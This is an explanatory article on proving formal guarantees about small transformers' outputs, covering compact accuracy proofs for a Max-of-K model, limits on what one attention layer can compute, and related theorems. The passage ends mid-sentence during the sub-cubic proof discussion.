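# Formal guarantees about the outputs of small transformers, and how far they extend to real language models

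## The small transformer and what a proof about it consists of

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and other large language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are units of text such as a word, part of a word or a number, and its output is a score for every token that could come next. The set of tokens a model can read or write is its vocabulary, and *v* is the size of that set. Training produces the rule that turns the sequence into scores by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. After training, the weights are fixed, and the model is an ordinary mathematical function with known constants. In principle, a mathematician can therefore prove statements about its outputs, as with a polynomial, instead of running it on many inputs and reporting the results.

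Some AI safety researchers want such proofs because a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried. Proofs are harder for larger models, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 96 layers, so researchers began with something close to the smallest transformer that can do a task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained single-layer models on a task called Max-of-K. The input is K numbers, each one a token, and the correct output is the largest. With K = 4 and the numbers 0 to 63 as the vocabulary, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, few enough for a computer to try them all.

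### From tokens to the top choice

The model contains an embedding table with one row of *d* numbers for each token in the vocabulary (here *d* = 32) and a second table with one row for each position in the sequence. If the input is 17, 42, 8, 23, the model represents the 42 by adding the row for "42" to the row for "second position". Each of the four positions now has a vector of 32 numbers, and no information has yet moved between positions.

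Attention moves information from all four positions to the last one, whose output is the only one that counts in this task. One weight matrix turns the last position's vector into a "query". Another turns every position's vector into a "key". The dot product of the query with a key, divided by √*d*, is the attention score of that position. A function called softmax then converts the four scores *s* into four positive attention weights *a* that add up to 1:

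$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The exponentials stretch the differences. Scores of 4, 2, 0 and 0 become attention weights of about 85%, 12%, 2% and 2%.

Two more matrices, called "value" and "output", transform the vector at each position. The attention head (the unit that does all this) then sums the transformed vectors in proportion to the attention weights. The model adds that sum to the last position's original vector. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the resulting 32 numbers into 64 logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A logit is a token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. If the model does not sample at random, it outputs the token with the highest logit, called the argmax.

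The correct output for this input is 42. The margin of 42 over another token is the logit of 42 minus the logit of that token, and the model is correct exactly when the margin is positive for all 63 other tokens. The model has 8,320 parameters.

### One formula, three paths

All of these steps fit into one line. Let *x* be the input written as a matrix with one row per position, each row holding a 1 in the column of its token and zeros elsewhere. Let $W_E$ and $P$ be the token and position tables, let $W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O$ and $W_U$ be the query, key, value, output and unembedding matrices, and let the subscript *q* pick out the last position. Then

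$$\text{logits} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\overbrace{(x_qW_E+P_q)\,W_QW_K^{\top}\,(xW_E+P)^{\top}}^{\text{QK circuit}}}{\sqrt d}\right)\cdot\underbrace{(xW_E+P)\,W_VW_OW_U}_{\text{OV circuit}}\;+\;\underbrace{(x_qW_E+P_q)\,W_U}_{\text{direct path}}$$

The three labels come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021), which multiplies out a transformer's layers into a sum where each term follows one route from input tokens to logits. The QK circuit is the product of matrices that sets how much one token attends to another. The OV circuit is the product that sets how an attended token changes the logits. The direct path runs from the last token to the logits and bypasses attention, so it can only express which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

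Multiplying the matrices together makes the model easier to interpret. The 32 coordinates of an internal vector have no individual meaning, because rotating them all, along with every matrix that acts on them, would leave the outputs unchanged. The products no longer contain these coordinates. Setting position aside, each of the three products is a *v* × *v* table with tokens on both sides: last token against attended token for the QK circuit, attended token against output token for the OV circuit, and last token against output token for the direct path. Position adds two small tables, one for its effect on attention and one for its effect on the logits. Gross and colleagues compute with exactly these five tables.

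In terms of the tables (and again leaving out position), the margin of the right token *m* over a rival *r* is

$$\sum_i a_i\,\big(\text{OV}[t_i,m]-\text{OV}[t_i,r]\big)+\big(\text{D}[t_q,m]-\text{D}[t_q,r]\big)$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position *i* and D is the direct-path table. Everything here is addition and multiplication of known entries except the attention weights $a_i$. If one ran the model once, recorded those weights and held them fixed, the logits would be a linear function of the input tokens, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The softmax is where a proof about this model has to do its work.

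Researchers simplify the model so that the same algebra applies. They leave out the MLP layers, blocks of artificial neurons that apply a curved function to each of many sums, because one cannot multiply matrices through a curved function. They also leave out layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the vector itself. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and Elhage and colleagues call their absence a major weakness of the work. They consider the lack of normalisation more superficial, because all of it except the variable rescaling can be folded into neighbouring matrices. The attention-only transformer, which has attention heads but no MLP layers, is still used as a test bed. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) bases its analysis on the same two vocabulary-by-vocabulary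 matrices.

### Skip-trigrams, and why tokens compete

From the tables, Elhage and colleagues drew the bolder conclusion that a one-layer attention-only model is an ensemble of a bigram model (the direct path) and several "skip-trigram" models (the heads). In a skip-trigram "A … B C", the logit of C goes up or down if A occurred earlier and B is the current token. The QK table holds the strength of the link between B and A, and the OV table holds the effect of A on C. On their account, one could therefore read the model's behaviour off its weights without running it.

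They did this for language models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, mostly with twelve heads, and the largest entries often made sense. For example, "Israel" followed later by "K" raises the score of "nes", as in Knesset. By a summary measure based on eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copied earlier tokens. The tables also exposed mistakes that would be hard to explain from the outputs alone. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This can be deduced from the form of the weights, because the strength of the head's effect on "keep … in mind" is the product of one number for the pair (keep, in) and another for the pair (keep, mind).

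This understanding is modest, though. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but one OV table for such a vocabulary has some 2.5 billion entries, far too many for anyone to hold in mind. Elhage and colleagues compare knowing it to knowing a giant linear regression or a large database.

The skip-trigram claim is false as exact mathematics, because whether a skip-trigram fires depends on what else is in the text. Attention weights add up to 1, so when one token's weight rises, the total weight on the others falls. In the example above, the token with score 2 received 12% of the attention. Deleting the token with score 4 from the input raises that share to 79%, although no entry in any table has changed.

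The gap is one of kind, because no set of skip-trigrams can solve the following puzzle. The first token is A or B, the second is C or D, and the third is always Z. The correct next token is T if the first two are A C or B D, and F if they are A D or B C. A set of skip-trigrams gives T a margin over F equal to a contribution from the first token, plus one from the second, plus a constant. To solve the puzzle, this margin would have to be positive for A C and B D and negative for A D and B C. But the margins for A C and B D have the same sum as the margins for A D and B C, since each pair uses A, B, C and D once and the constant twice, and a positive sum cannot equal a negative one.

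One attention layer with two heads solves the task. The first head has a very high attention score for B, very low scores for A and Z, and an OV row of zeros for B. When B is present, it gets all the attention and the head adds nothing. When A is present, the attention falls on C or D, and the head raises T or F accordingly. The second head does the same with A and B exchanged and the outputs swapped.

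Elhage and colleagues noted in a footnote that the attention pattern technically depends on all possible source tokens. So a milder reading is still possible, in which the table entries are correct and the skip-trigrams they describe compete with one another. How much this competition matters in practice is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from a real language model.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They trained auxiliary networks to pick out recurring patterns, or "features", in the output of each attention head, then tried to predict from the weights when each feature would be active. About 100 skip-gram rules (an earlier token paired with the current one) described a majority of features well, though less well in higher layers. They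 also found "absence rules", in which a distracting token draws attention away and suppresses the feature. For example, one feature responds to the end of a web address, after "://" and "com", unless "twitter" appears in the sequence. Such distractors are common even in the first layer, where the paper's counts range from over a quarter of features to a majority, depending on the passage of the paper and what is being counted. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram pattern also contained the distractor. When the researchers inserted one to four copies of the distractor, the feature's activity fell further with each copy.

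Skip-trigrams are therefore a decent approximation of typical behaviour, but a proof cannot rely on that approximation. If "twitter" is a legal input, the proof has to cover it, however rarely it appears.

### An argument for any weights, a computation on these

Unlike a proof, a test on a sample of inputs leaves the rest unchecked. Suppose a Max-of-4 model answers 3,000 randomly chosen inputs correctly. A statistician can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.1%. This test is quick and quite informative, but the model could still be wrong on more than 16,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the test doesn't show which ones. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise research on the insides of models because it examines one input at a time and its findings aren't guaranteed to hold for neighbouring inputs.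 They instead run a whole bounded set of inputs through the transformer at once and certify, for instance, that the ranking of the most-attended tokens is stable across the set.

A guarantee needs a domain, meaning the set or distribution of inputs it covers, and a specification, a precise and checkable statement of what counts as a correct output. Gross and colleagues put their claims in the form

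$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal D}\,\big[f(l,\mathcal M(t))\big]\;\ge\; b$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the model, $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of inputs *t* with their right answers *l*, and *f* is a scoring rule, set to 1 when the model's top choice is right and 0 otherwise. All inputs have equal weight, so the left side is the model's accuracy and *b* is a lower bound on it.

The proof has two parts. The first is an argument, Q, which people work out once. It shows that for any weights in a model of this shape, a procedure C returns a number no higher than the model's true score. The second is the record of running C on the weights of the particular trained model, which gives the number *b*. Q also holds for an untrained model, for which C would return a low number. Because the list of weights alone is much longer than any reasonable Q, the length of the proof is effectively the length of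 the computation.

The simplest proof uses brute force. C runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs and returns the fraction it gets right. Q is then a single line, because the bound equals the accuracy by definition. But each additional number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64.

At the opposite extreme, C ignores the weights and returns 0. This bound is sound, meaning never wrong, because no model has an accuracy below 0%. It is also vacuous, meaning too loose to be informative. Gross and colleagues measure tightness as the bound divided by the true accuracy, so brute force scores 1 and this empty proof scores 0. If a model is right 99.9% of the time and a proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 50%, the tightness is about one half. The gap reflects what the proof failed to capture and is not evidence that the model errs often.

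Soundness is easy to get and tightness is not, as a natural first attempt on Max-of-K illustrates. A weighted average can never fall below its smallest member or rise above its largest:

$$\min_i u_i \;\le\; \sum_i a_i u_i \;\le\; \max_i u_i$$

The attention term in the margin is such an average, with $u_i$ standing for the bracketed OV difference at position *i*. So C could skip the softmax, assume for every input that all attention goes to the most harmful token, and add up the remaining terms. The resulting bound would be sound, but it would be 0%, because the assumption allows the model to put no attention on the largest number, and the model cannot report that number without attending to it. A useful proof must use the trained QK table to show that attention on the largest number cannot drop that far.

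Even a finished proof of this kind does not account for rounding error. Q is a statement about real numbers, but C and the model run on a computer that rounds after every step. Accounting for this requires subtracting two small bounds from *b*, one on the rounding error in C and one on the rounding error in the model's score. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can supply these bounds but leave this for later work, so their theorems describe the model as it would behave in exact arithmetic.

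## Choosing the claim to prove

The accuracy bound of Gross and colleagues is one of at least six kinds of guarantee that researchers have worked on. These differ in the inputs they cover and in what they establish about the outputs. In the table, $z_k(t)$ is the logit of token *k* on input *t*, and top(*t*) is the token with the highest logit. The examples are illustrations, not results.

| The claim covers | Formal statement | Example |
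|---|---|---|
| the average over a distribution | $\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal D}[f(l,\mathcal M(t))]\ge b$ | A Max-of-4 model is right on at least half of all inputs. |
| every input in a set *S* | $\text{top}(t)=y$ for all $t\in S$ | The next token is "Paris" whatever 100 tokens come before the question. |
| every small perturbation of one input *x* | $\text{top}(x')=\text{top}(x)$ whenever $\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$ | A film review still counts as positive if one word's vector moves by up to 0.01. |
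| every input in a finite domain *D*, compared with a program *P* | $\text{top}(t)=P(t)$ for all $t\in D$ | For all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, the model gives the same sum as a calculator. |
| every prompt | $L_k\le z_k(t)\le U_k$ for all *t* | No prompt raises the logit of "Paris" above 40. |
| all random replies *y* to one prompt *p* | $\Pr_{y\sim\mathcal M(p)}[\,y\text{ breaks the rule}\,]\le\delta$ | At most one reply in 10,000 to this prompt contains a phone number. |

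A bound on average accuracy does not show which inputs the model gets wrong, and a user could deliberately choose those inputs. The bound also no longer applies if the distribution of inputs changes. But if all *N* inputs have equal weight, a bound showing that the model is right on more than *N* − 1 of them proves that it is right on all of them.

A claim that the output stays the same, whether over a set of inputs or under small perturbations, must hold for every input in its domain. But it doesn't establish that the output is correct, since a model that always outputs "Paris" would satisfy both kinds of claim. Perturbation claims are also a poor fit for text. Most vectors near the vector for "good" don't correspond to any word, so the proof covers many inputs that nobody can type. It covers replacing "good" with "fine" only if ε is at least the distance between their vectors.

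If we prove that a transformer's outputs match those of a correct program, we know that the outputs are correct. Such a program is easy to write for addition, but nobody knows how to write one for "a helpful answer".

A range for each token's logit covers the most inputs but is the weakest guarantee. It can rule out a token as the top choice only if that token's range lies entirely below another's. For example, if the logit for "Paris" is never below 5 and the logit for some rare token is never above 3, the rare token is never the top choice. This cannot work for two ordinary words, however tight the bounds, because each is the top choice on some prompt, which means their ranges overlap.

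### Why "never" fails under sampling

"The model never outputs token X" looks like the obvious thing to prove about a dangerous or forbidden token. Suppose the model samples plainly, which means that it draws each token with exactly the probability that softmax assigns to it:

$$p_X=\frac{e^{z_X}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

An exponential is always positive, so $p_X$ is positive for every token on every prompt. The claim is therefore false for every such model, however it is trained.

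The probability of X cannot even shrink towards zero as prompts get longer. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) contains the underlying proof. The vectors that enter the first layer come from a bounded set, because the vocabulary is finite and the position vectors are bounded. Attention takes averages, and an average of vectors can't be larger than the largest of them, however many there are. The remaining operations are continuous, so they also map bounded regions to bounded regions. After any fixed number of layers, the logits therefore lie in a finite range that does not depend on the length of the prompt. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) applies this to the token that ends a reply. That token's probability stays above some fixed ε > 0, so the model's replies end with probability one. The same reasoning gives a positive lower bound on the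 probability of X.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and logits between −20 and 20, the floor ε is only about 10⁻²². Still, the chance of avoiding X in *N* draws is at most (1 − ε)^*N*, which goes to zero as *N* grows. A developer can guarantee that X never appears by deleting it from the list of candidate tokens before each draw, but that guarantee comes from the sampling code and doesn't depend on the weights.

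There are two provable substitutes. One is an upper bound on the probability of X. If the top logit exceeds the logit of X by at least *g* on every input in the domain, then $p_X\le e^{-g}$. A gap of 30 keeps the probability of producing X below 10⁻¹³ per token and below 10⁻¹⁰ for a reply of 1,000 tokens. Because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input, the gap must hold after every partial reply that sampling could produce, including very strange ones.

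The other substitute is that X is never the top choice, which is enough for a model that always outputs its top choice. Sometimes the proof needs only the model's last matrix, which contains a weight vector for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of its weight vector with the model's final hidden vector. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, and X's weight vector lies inside the triangle formed by those of three other tokens. Then, whatever the hidden vector is, X's logit is a weighted average of the other three logits and cannot exceed the largest of them, so no prompt can make X the top choice.

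Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, turned this into an exact test. For each token, a linear programme either finds a hidden vector that gives the token the highest logit or proves that none exists (within coordinates of −100 to 100). They tested 7 language models and 143 translation models. Only 13 of the translation models had tokens that could never get the highest logit, and these were rare, noisy vocabulary entries. So the last matrix almost never rules out a token that anybody would worry about. But finding a hidden vector doesn't show that the model can output the token, because there may be no prompt that produces that vector. Proving that no prompt produces a vector that would make the token win requires analysing the layers below.

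### What one attention layer cannot compute

All of these claims concern one set of trained weights. Other theorems hold for every setting of the weights, so the general argument Q is the whole proof and there is no computation C to run. Most of these theorems show that a model of a certain shape must give a wrong output somewhere, however well anyone trains it.

The best-known example concerns the induction-heads task, in which the model must find the previous occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. After "Harry Potter … Harry", for example, it should output "Potter". *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) derives a limit from a game between two people. Alice holds *k* secret bits, and Bob holds a number *i* and wants to know the *i*-th bit. Alice may send one message, without knowing *i*. The message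 must contain at least *k* bits. With fewer, she would send the same message for two different secrets, and Bob would get the wrong answer for one of them when *i* is a position where they differ.

Now suppose that a one-layer transformer solves the induction-heads task. Alice and Bob write out a sequence in which each secret bit follows a marker. Bob sets the marker before the *i*-th bit to "?" and all other markers to 0, and a final "?" ends the sequence. With the secret 1, 0, 1 and *i* = 2, they get

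$$0\;\mathbf{1}\;\;?\;\mathbf{0}\;\;0\;\mathbf{1}\;\;?$$

The correct output at the end is whatever followed the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob wants. An attention head returns a weighted average, so Bob can compute this output without seeing Alice's tokens if she sends him their average and total weight for each head. If the model has *h* heads, vectors of *m* numbers and *p* bits of precision per number, the length of her message in bits is proportional to *hmp*. The message must contain at least *k* bits, so *hmp* has to grow in proportion to the length of the input. A two-layer model can do the task with a constant number of heads, a constant width and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

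The proof lets Bob compute anything from the average, so the result still holds if an MLP of any size follows the attention layer. The bound is weak for real models. For a layer with GPT-2 small's 12 heads and 768 dimensions, at 16 bits, the product of these three numbers is about 147,000, but GPT-2 small reads at most 1,024 tokens, so the theorem rules out nothing there. Where the theorem does apply, it proves that some input gets a wrong output, but not which input or how many.

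Precision belongs in the product because a single number with enough digits can hold the entire input. In an example from *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024), one head subtracts the last symbol of a string from the first, then adds a tenth of the difference between the next pair inward, a hundredth of the one after, and so on. The total is zero exactly when the string is a palindrome, and a tiny MLP can check whether it is zero. Because Kozachinskiy allows unlimited precision, the proof has to limit the size of the MLP instead. With that limit, one layer of limited width still fails at other tasks, such as looking up an entry in a list and using it as the address of a second lookup.

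In *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One*, Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues (2026) needed no limit on either width or precision, at the price of leaving out the MLP. Their task has only four tokens. The model reads two items, a selector (1 or 2) and a fixed query token, and must output the first or the second item accordingly. A single head fails as soon as both orders of two items *a* and *b* can occur. Take the logit of *a* minus the logit of *b*, and multiply it by the softmax denominator, which is positive and so does not change the sign. What remains is a sum of one term *S* from the selector and one term *P* from everything else. A correct model would need

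$$\begin{aligned}
a\,b\,1:&\quad S_1+P_{ab}>0 \qquad & b\,a\,2:&\quad S_2+P_{ba}>0\\
a\,b\,2:&\quad S_2+P_{ab}<0 \qquad & b\,a\,1:&\quad S_1+P_{ba}<0
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the top two inequalities gives $S_1+S_2+P_{ab}+P_{ba}>0$, while adding the bottom two gives $S_1+S_2+P_{ab}+P_{ba}<0$. Both can't be true, so the model gets at least one of the four inputs wrong. If all ordered pairs of different items are possible, the inputs fall into such groups of four, so no one-head model can be more than 75% accurate, whatever its weights.

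Two heads avoid the contradiction because each has its own denominator. Multiplying by both denominators leaves products of a selector term and a term from the other tokens. The result is not a simple sum of *S* and *P*, so adding up the inequalities no longer produces a contradiction. In the construction of Tesfaye and colleagues, one head favours the first item and the other favours the second. Selector 2 has a very low attention score in the second head, leaving more attention for the other tokens, mostly the second item. Over both heads, the second item gets about 0.75 units of attention and the first about 0.69. Training finds such solutions. In experiments on all ordered pairs, two-head models reached 100%, while one-head models stayed between about 65% and 72%, below their theoretical ceiling.

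Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, extended the separation to any number of heads. Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. They proved that *k* heads can compute the parity of *k* bits but not of *k* + 1, at any width and precision. Multiplying out the *k* denominators leaves a sum of products, each with *k* factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit. With *k* + 1 bits, every product ignores at least one of them. Flipping an ignored bit changes the parity of the input but not the value of the product, so summing the results for all even inputs and subtracting those for all odd inputs gives zero. A model that computed parity correctly would give a nonzero total. The puzzle with A or B followed by C or D, which no set of skip-trigrams can solve, is equivalent to two-bit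 parity, so this theorem shows that one head cannot solve it, although two can.

How much of this still holds with an MLP depends on the MLP's size. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, allowed a ratio of two polynomials after the attention layer and proved that, to compute parity, the number of heads times the degree of the polynomials must be at least a quarter of the number of bits. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, showed that no one-layer transformer of fixed size, even with an MLP, computes parity at all input lengths. They counted how many single-bit flips change the output, averaged over inputs of *n* bits. This average is *n* for parity, but for a one-layer transformer it grows only about as fast as the square root of *n*.

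### One symbol in a long input

The older result on parity covers any fixed number of layers, but it limits the model's confidence, not its top choice. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that changing any one symbol before the last changes the final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by *n*, the length of the input. If all attention scores lie between −*A* and *A*, no position can get more than $e^{2A}/(n-1)$ of the attention. The changed symbol therefore has little effect on any other position in the first layer, and Hahn extends the bound to the later layers one by one. Changing any bit flips the parity, so on long inputs the model must give nearly equal probabilities to strings with opposite answers.

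This is also a positive guarantee, since changing one symbol in a long enough prompt cannot overturn a fixed margin. But the constants make it useless at ordinary prompt lengths. With *A* = 5, the cap on a single attention weight drops below 100% only beyond 22,000 tokens, and the constant in the final bound for a one-layer, one-head model is nearly two billion times the distance between the two symbols' vectors.

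Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed how little the lemma restricts the top choice. They gave explicit weights for a two-layer transformer that computes parity correctly at every length. Its first layer attends equally to all positions, which gives the fraction of 1s, *k*/*n*. An MLP compares this with each position's fraction *i*/*n* and marks position *k*. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even ones, so the sign of their difference shows whether *k* is odd. The top choice is always correct, but for even *n* the output logit is at most 2/*n*² in size, or two millionths at *n* = 1,000, so sampling from the model at that length would be right only about half the time.

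Chiang and Cholak then fixed the low confidence as well, using layer normalisation. This rescales a vector to a standard size, however small it was, and so can magnify the tiny margin without limit. Hahn's proof assumes that no step does this. The fix works only if the normalisation leaves out ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero. As far as they knew, every implementation includes ε, and with it confidence still falls as the input grows.

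Their network also needs to know the input length in advance to compute *i*/*n*. Kozachinskiy and colleagues have since built a four-layer transformer for parity that doesn't need the length in advance or use normalisation. All of these networks were built by hand. Chiang and Cholak could not train transformers to compute parity, so the existence of weights that compute it is no evidence that a trained model has them.

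### Different prompts, different states

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer language model with any number of layers almost surely gives different final hidden vectors to different prompts. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random weights with which training begins. For any two prompts, the distance between their hidden vectors is a very smooth ("real-analytic") function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. The researchers rule out the first case by giving one setting of the weights where the distance is not zero. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the exceptional sets together still have no volume. Each step of gradient descent is also smooth and cannot squeeze a region with volume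 into a set without any, so the result still holds after training.

In tests on about 5 billion pairs of prompts, no two prompts produced the same final vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports the same result for models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families, including when activations are rounded to 8 bits.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and on a computer it must have exceptions. GPT-2 small has about 2^15,990 possible prompts of 1,024 tokens. Its final vector has 768 coordinates, so at 16 bits each there are only 2^12,288 possible vectors, and some prompts must share one. These collisions may be too rare for anyone to encounter in practice.

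The theorem implies very little about outputs, because it sets no minimum distance between the hidden vectors. Two prompts can have different vectors and the same top choice, and most prompts share their top choice with many others, since there are far more prompts than tokens. But the theorem does rule out one way of proving that an output stays the same. Someone who wants to show that an extra sentence in the prompt doesn't change the answer cannot argue that the final vector stays the same, because the sentence almost surely changes it. The proof has to show that the change is too small to overcome the margin, or that it is in a direction that doesn't affect the top choice.

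## Proving the accuracy of a one-layer model

For Max-of-4, Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs with less computation than running the model on every one. They trained 151 models that differed only in their random seeds. Each model saw 384,000 random inputs during training, less than 2.5% of the possible ones, and each training run took less than an hour on one processor. On average, the trained models are right on 99.92% of all inputs and make about 13,000 mistakes each. The researchers could calculate this accuracy exactly because brute force is still feasible with four numbers, and they used it to measure how much of the true accuracy each less computationally demanding proof recovered. They also applied the proofs to 604 models with longer inputs, some of them with a vocabulary of 128.

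### What the models learned

All 151 models solve the task in the same way. They attend more to larger numbers, and they copy what they attend to.

The evidence for the first half comes from the QK table. Gross and colleagues analysed it with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a table as a sum of simple patterns. Each entry in a pattern is the product of a number for its row, a number for its column and the pattern's overall size, called the singular value. The largest singular value of the QK table is about 7,800 on average and the next is about 13, so a single pattern accounts for almost the whole table, which makes the table approximately "rank one". Within that pattern, the row numbers, one for each possible last token, are nearly identical, so the last token hardly affects where the attention goes. The column numbers, one for each attended token, rise steadily from token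 0 to token 63. The attention score (after division by √*d*) rises by 1.236 on average from one token to the next, so after softmax each number gets e^1.236 ≈ 3.44 times as much attention as the number just below it.

The OV table shows that the model copies the number it attends to, raising that number's logit by an average of 21.7 more than another number's. For numbers above about 6, the copied number's logit rises more than any of the other 63. Copying is less reliable for the smallest numbers, but this hardly affects accuracy, since only 2,401 of the 16.8 million inputs consist entirely of numbers below 7.

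The remaining parts of the model have little effect. Entries in the direct path are about 2.5 in size, and position adds only about 0.3 to an attention score. Zeroing the table of position's effects on attention changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

Interpretability researchers often use ablation, which means deleting part of a model and measuring the average effect, to show that the part is unimportant. This doesn't prove it, because the part could still change the output on particular inputs, and an average would hide this. A proof must assume that every part it doesn't explain takes the value that lowers the model's accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this a "pessimal ablation".

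### A margin worked out by hand

These averages are enough for a rough calculation of which inputs are easy to prove and which are hard. Suppose that half the positions hold 63 and the other half hold 62, as in 62, 63 or 62, 62, 63, 63. The larger number then gets 3.44/(3.44 + 1), or 77.5%, of the attention, and the smaller one gets 22.5%. Each raises its own logit by 21.7 relative to the other, so attention gives 63 a margin over 62 of

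$$(0.775-0.225)\times 21.7\approx 11.9$$

At worst, the direct path lowers the logit of 63 by about 2.5 and raises the logit of 62 by the same amount, reducing this margin by 5.1. The margin stays positive, so the answer is right.

With the input 62, 62, 62, 63, the single 63 gets only 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53.4%, of the attention, and the three copies of 62 get the rest. The margin from attention shrinks to about 1.5. The direct path could subtract 5.1, so the calculation is inconclusive. The model may well be right, because the direct path mainly favours larger numbers, whatever the last token is. But a proof that uses only the size of the direct-path entries has to count this input as a possible mistake.

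Lowering the three copies by one more step removes the problem. For 61, 61, 61, 63, the largest number gets 3.44² ≈ 11.8 times the attention of each 61, and the margin is about 12.9. The hard inputs are those with several copies of a number just below the maximum.

### Brute force and the cubic proof

The brute-force proof checks the model on every input, so its bound equals the true accuracy. It takes about 2⁴⁷ floating-point operations (FLOPs, individual additions or multiplications). Stopping halfway would prove only about half the accuracy, since the model could be wrong on every unchecked input.

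A shorter proof has to show that the model is right on many inputs at once. Jason Gross, the study's lead author, told Filan in the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that he found the shorter proofs by first deciding how much computation they could use. If the computation may grow with the cube of the vocabulary size, for instance, the proof can treat every combination of three tokens as a separate case. He then looked for the three tokens that captured most of the variation in the model's behaviour.

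For the cubic proof, these are the largest number in the input, the last number, and one other number. An input can contain more distinct numbers, but Gross and colleagues proved that this never lowers the model's worst-case performance. They call this a convexity argument.

To see how it works, fix the largest number *m*, the last number and a rival output *r*. For each token *t*, let $w_t$ be the exponential of its attention score, and let $u_t$ be the amount by which attending to *t* favours *m* over *r*. Now take two positions whose numbers can vary, and put *x* in one and *y* in the other. Let *A* be the sum of $w_tu_t$ over all the other positions, and let *B* be the sum of $w_t$ over them. If we leave out position, the margin from attention is

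$$\frac{A+w_xu_x+w_yu_y}{B+w_x+w_y}=\frac{(A+2w_xu_x)+(A+2w_yu_y)}{(B+2w_x)+(B+2w_y)}$$

The first brackets on the top and bottom of the right-hand side form the fraction for an input with *x* in both positions. The second brackets form the fraction for an input with *y* in both. Adding the numerators and denominators of two fractions gives a fraction between them, just as a student's pass rate over two years lies between the rates for each year. So the mixed input's margin is at least as large as the smaller of the two unmixed margins. If the model is right with *x*, *x* and with *y*, *y*, it is also right with *x*, *y*.

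Repeating this step shows that the worst case always has the same number in all the positions that can vary. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides of a talk on this work, explains more plainly that if a model succeeds when all these tokens are A, it also succeeds when they are better than A. Gross and colleagues call inputs with at most three distinct numbers (the largest, the last and one other) "pure". There are only about 179,000 of them, not counting reorderings.

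The proof saves work by counting inputs instead of testing each one. Suppose the last number is 40 and the largest, 60, is in one of the first three positions. That leaves two positions for smaller numbers. If 55 of the 60 possible numbers pass the test when they fill both positions, then all 55² pairs of them pass too. The 60 can be in any of three positions, so 60 tests prove that the model is right on 9,075 inputs. The proof counts the other 1,725 inputs in this group as wrong, because each contains at least one of the five numbers that failed.

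The proof must also account for position, because the same four numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different result. The researchers proved that checking two orders covers the worst case. The smaller number goes in the positions that attract the most attention in one order and the least in the other. For position's separate effect on the logits, they assumed that all the attention goes to the most harmful position. They also saved time by choosing the worst rival separately for each term in the sum. The sum might then combine the direct path's advantage for 12 with the copying advantage for 35, although no single rival could have both.

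The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ FLOPs and gives an average lower bound of 95.3% on accuracy. This leaves almost 790,000 inputs unproved, though the model gets only about 13,000 of them wrong. The rest of the gap comes from the proof's worst-case assumptions.

The cubic proof works through the inputs group by group, so the same computation can also give a valid bound for a different input distribution. Someone who expects large numbers to be more common, for example, can give the groups containing them more weight. The new bound may be much lower if the extra weight falls on groups for which the proof gives a weak bound.

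The proof requires surprisingly little understanding of the model. Gross told Filan that one only has to know that the model gets the right answer by paying attention to a single token. The proof doesn't use the fact that this token is the largest number, or that attention rises steadily with size.

### Treating the smaller numbers alike

A proof that uses less computation cannot check every combination of three tokens separately. The sub-cubic proofs therefore treat all numbers up to *m* − *g* alike, where *m* is the largest number and *g* is a chosen gap. This is reasonable only because attention increases with a number's size.

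The proof then needs four quantities for each group of inputs. Let *a* be the least attention that *m* can get, *c* the lead that *m* gains over its closest rival from full attention to *m*, *h* the greatest harm from attending to a smaller number instead, and *e* an allowance for the direct path and position. The model is right on the whole group if

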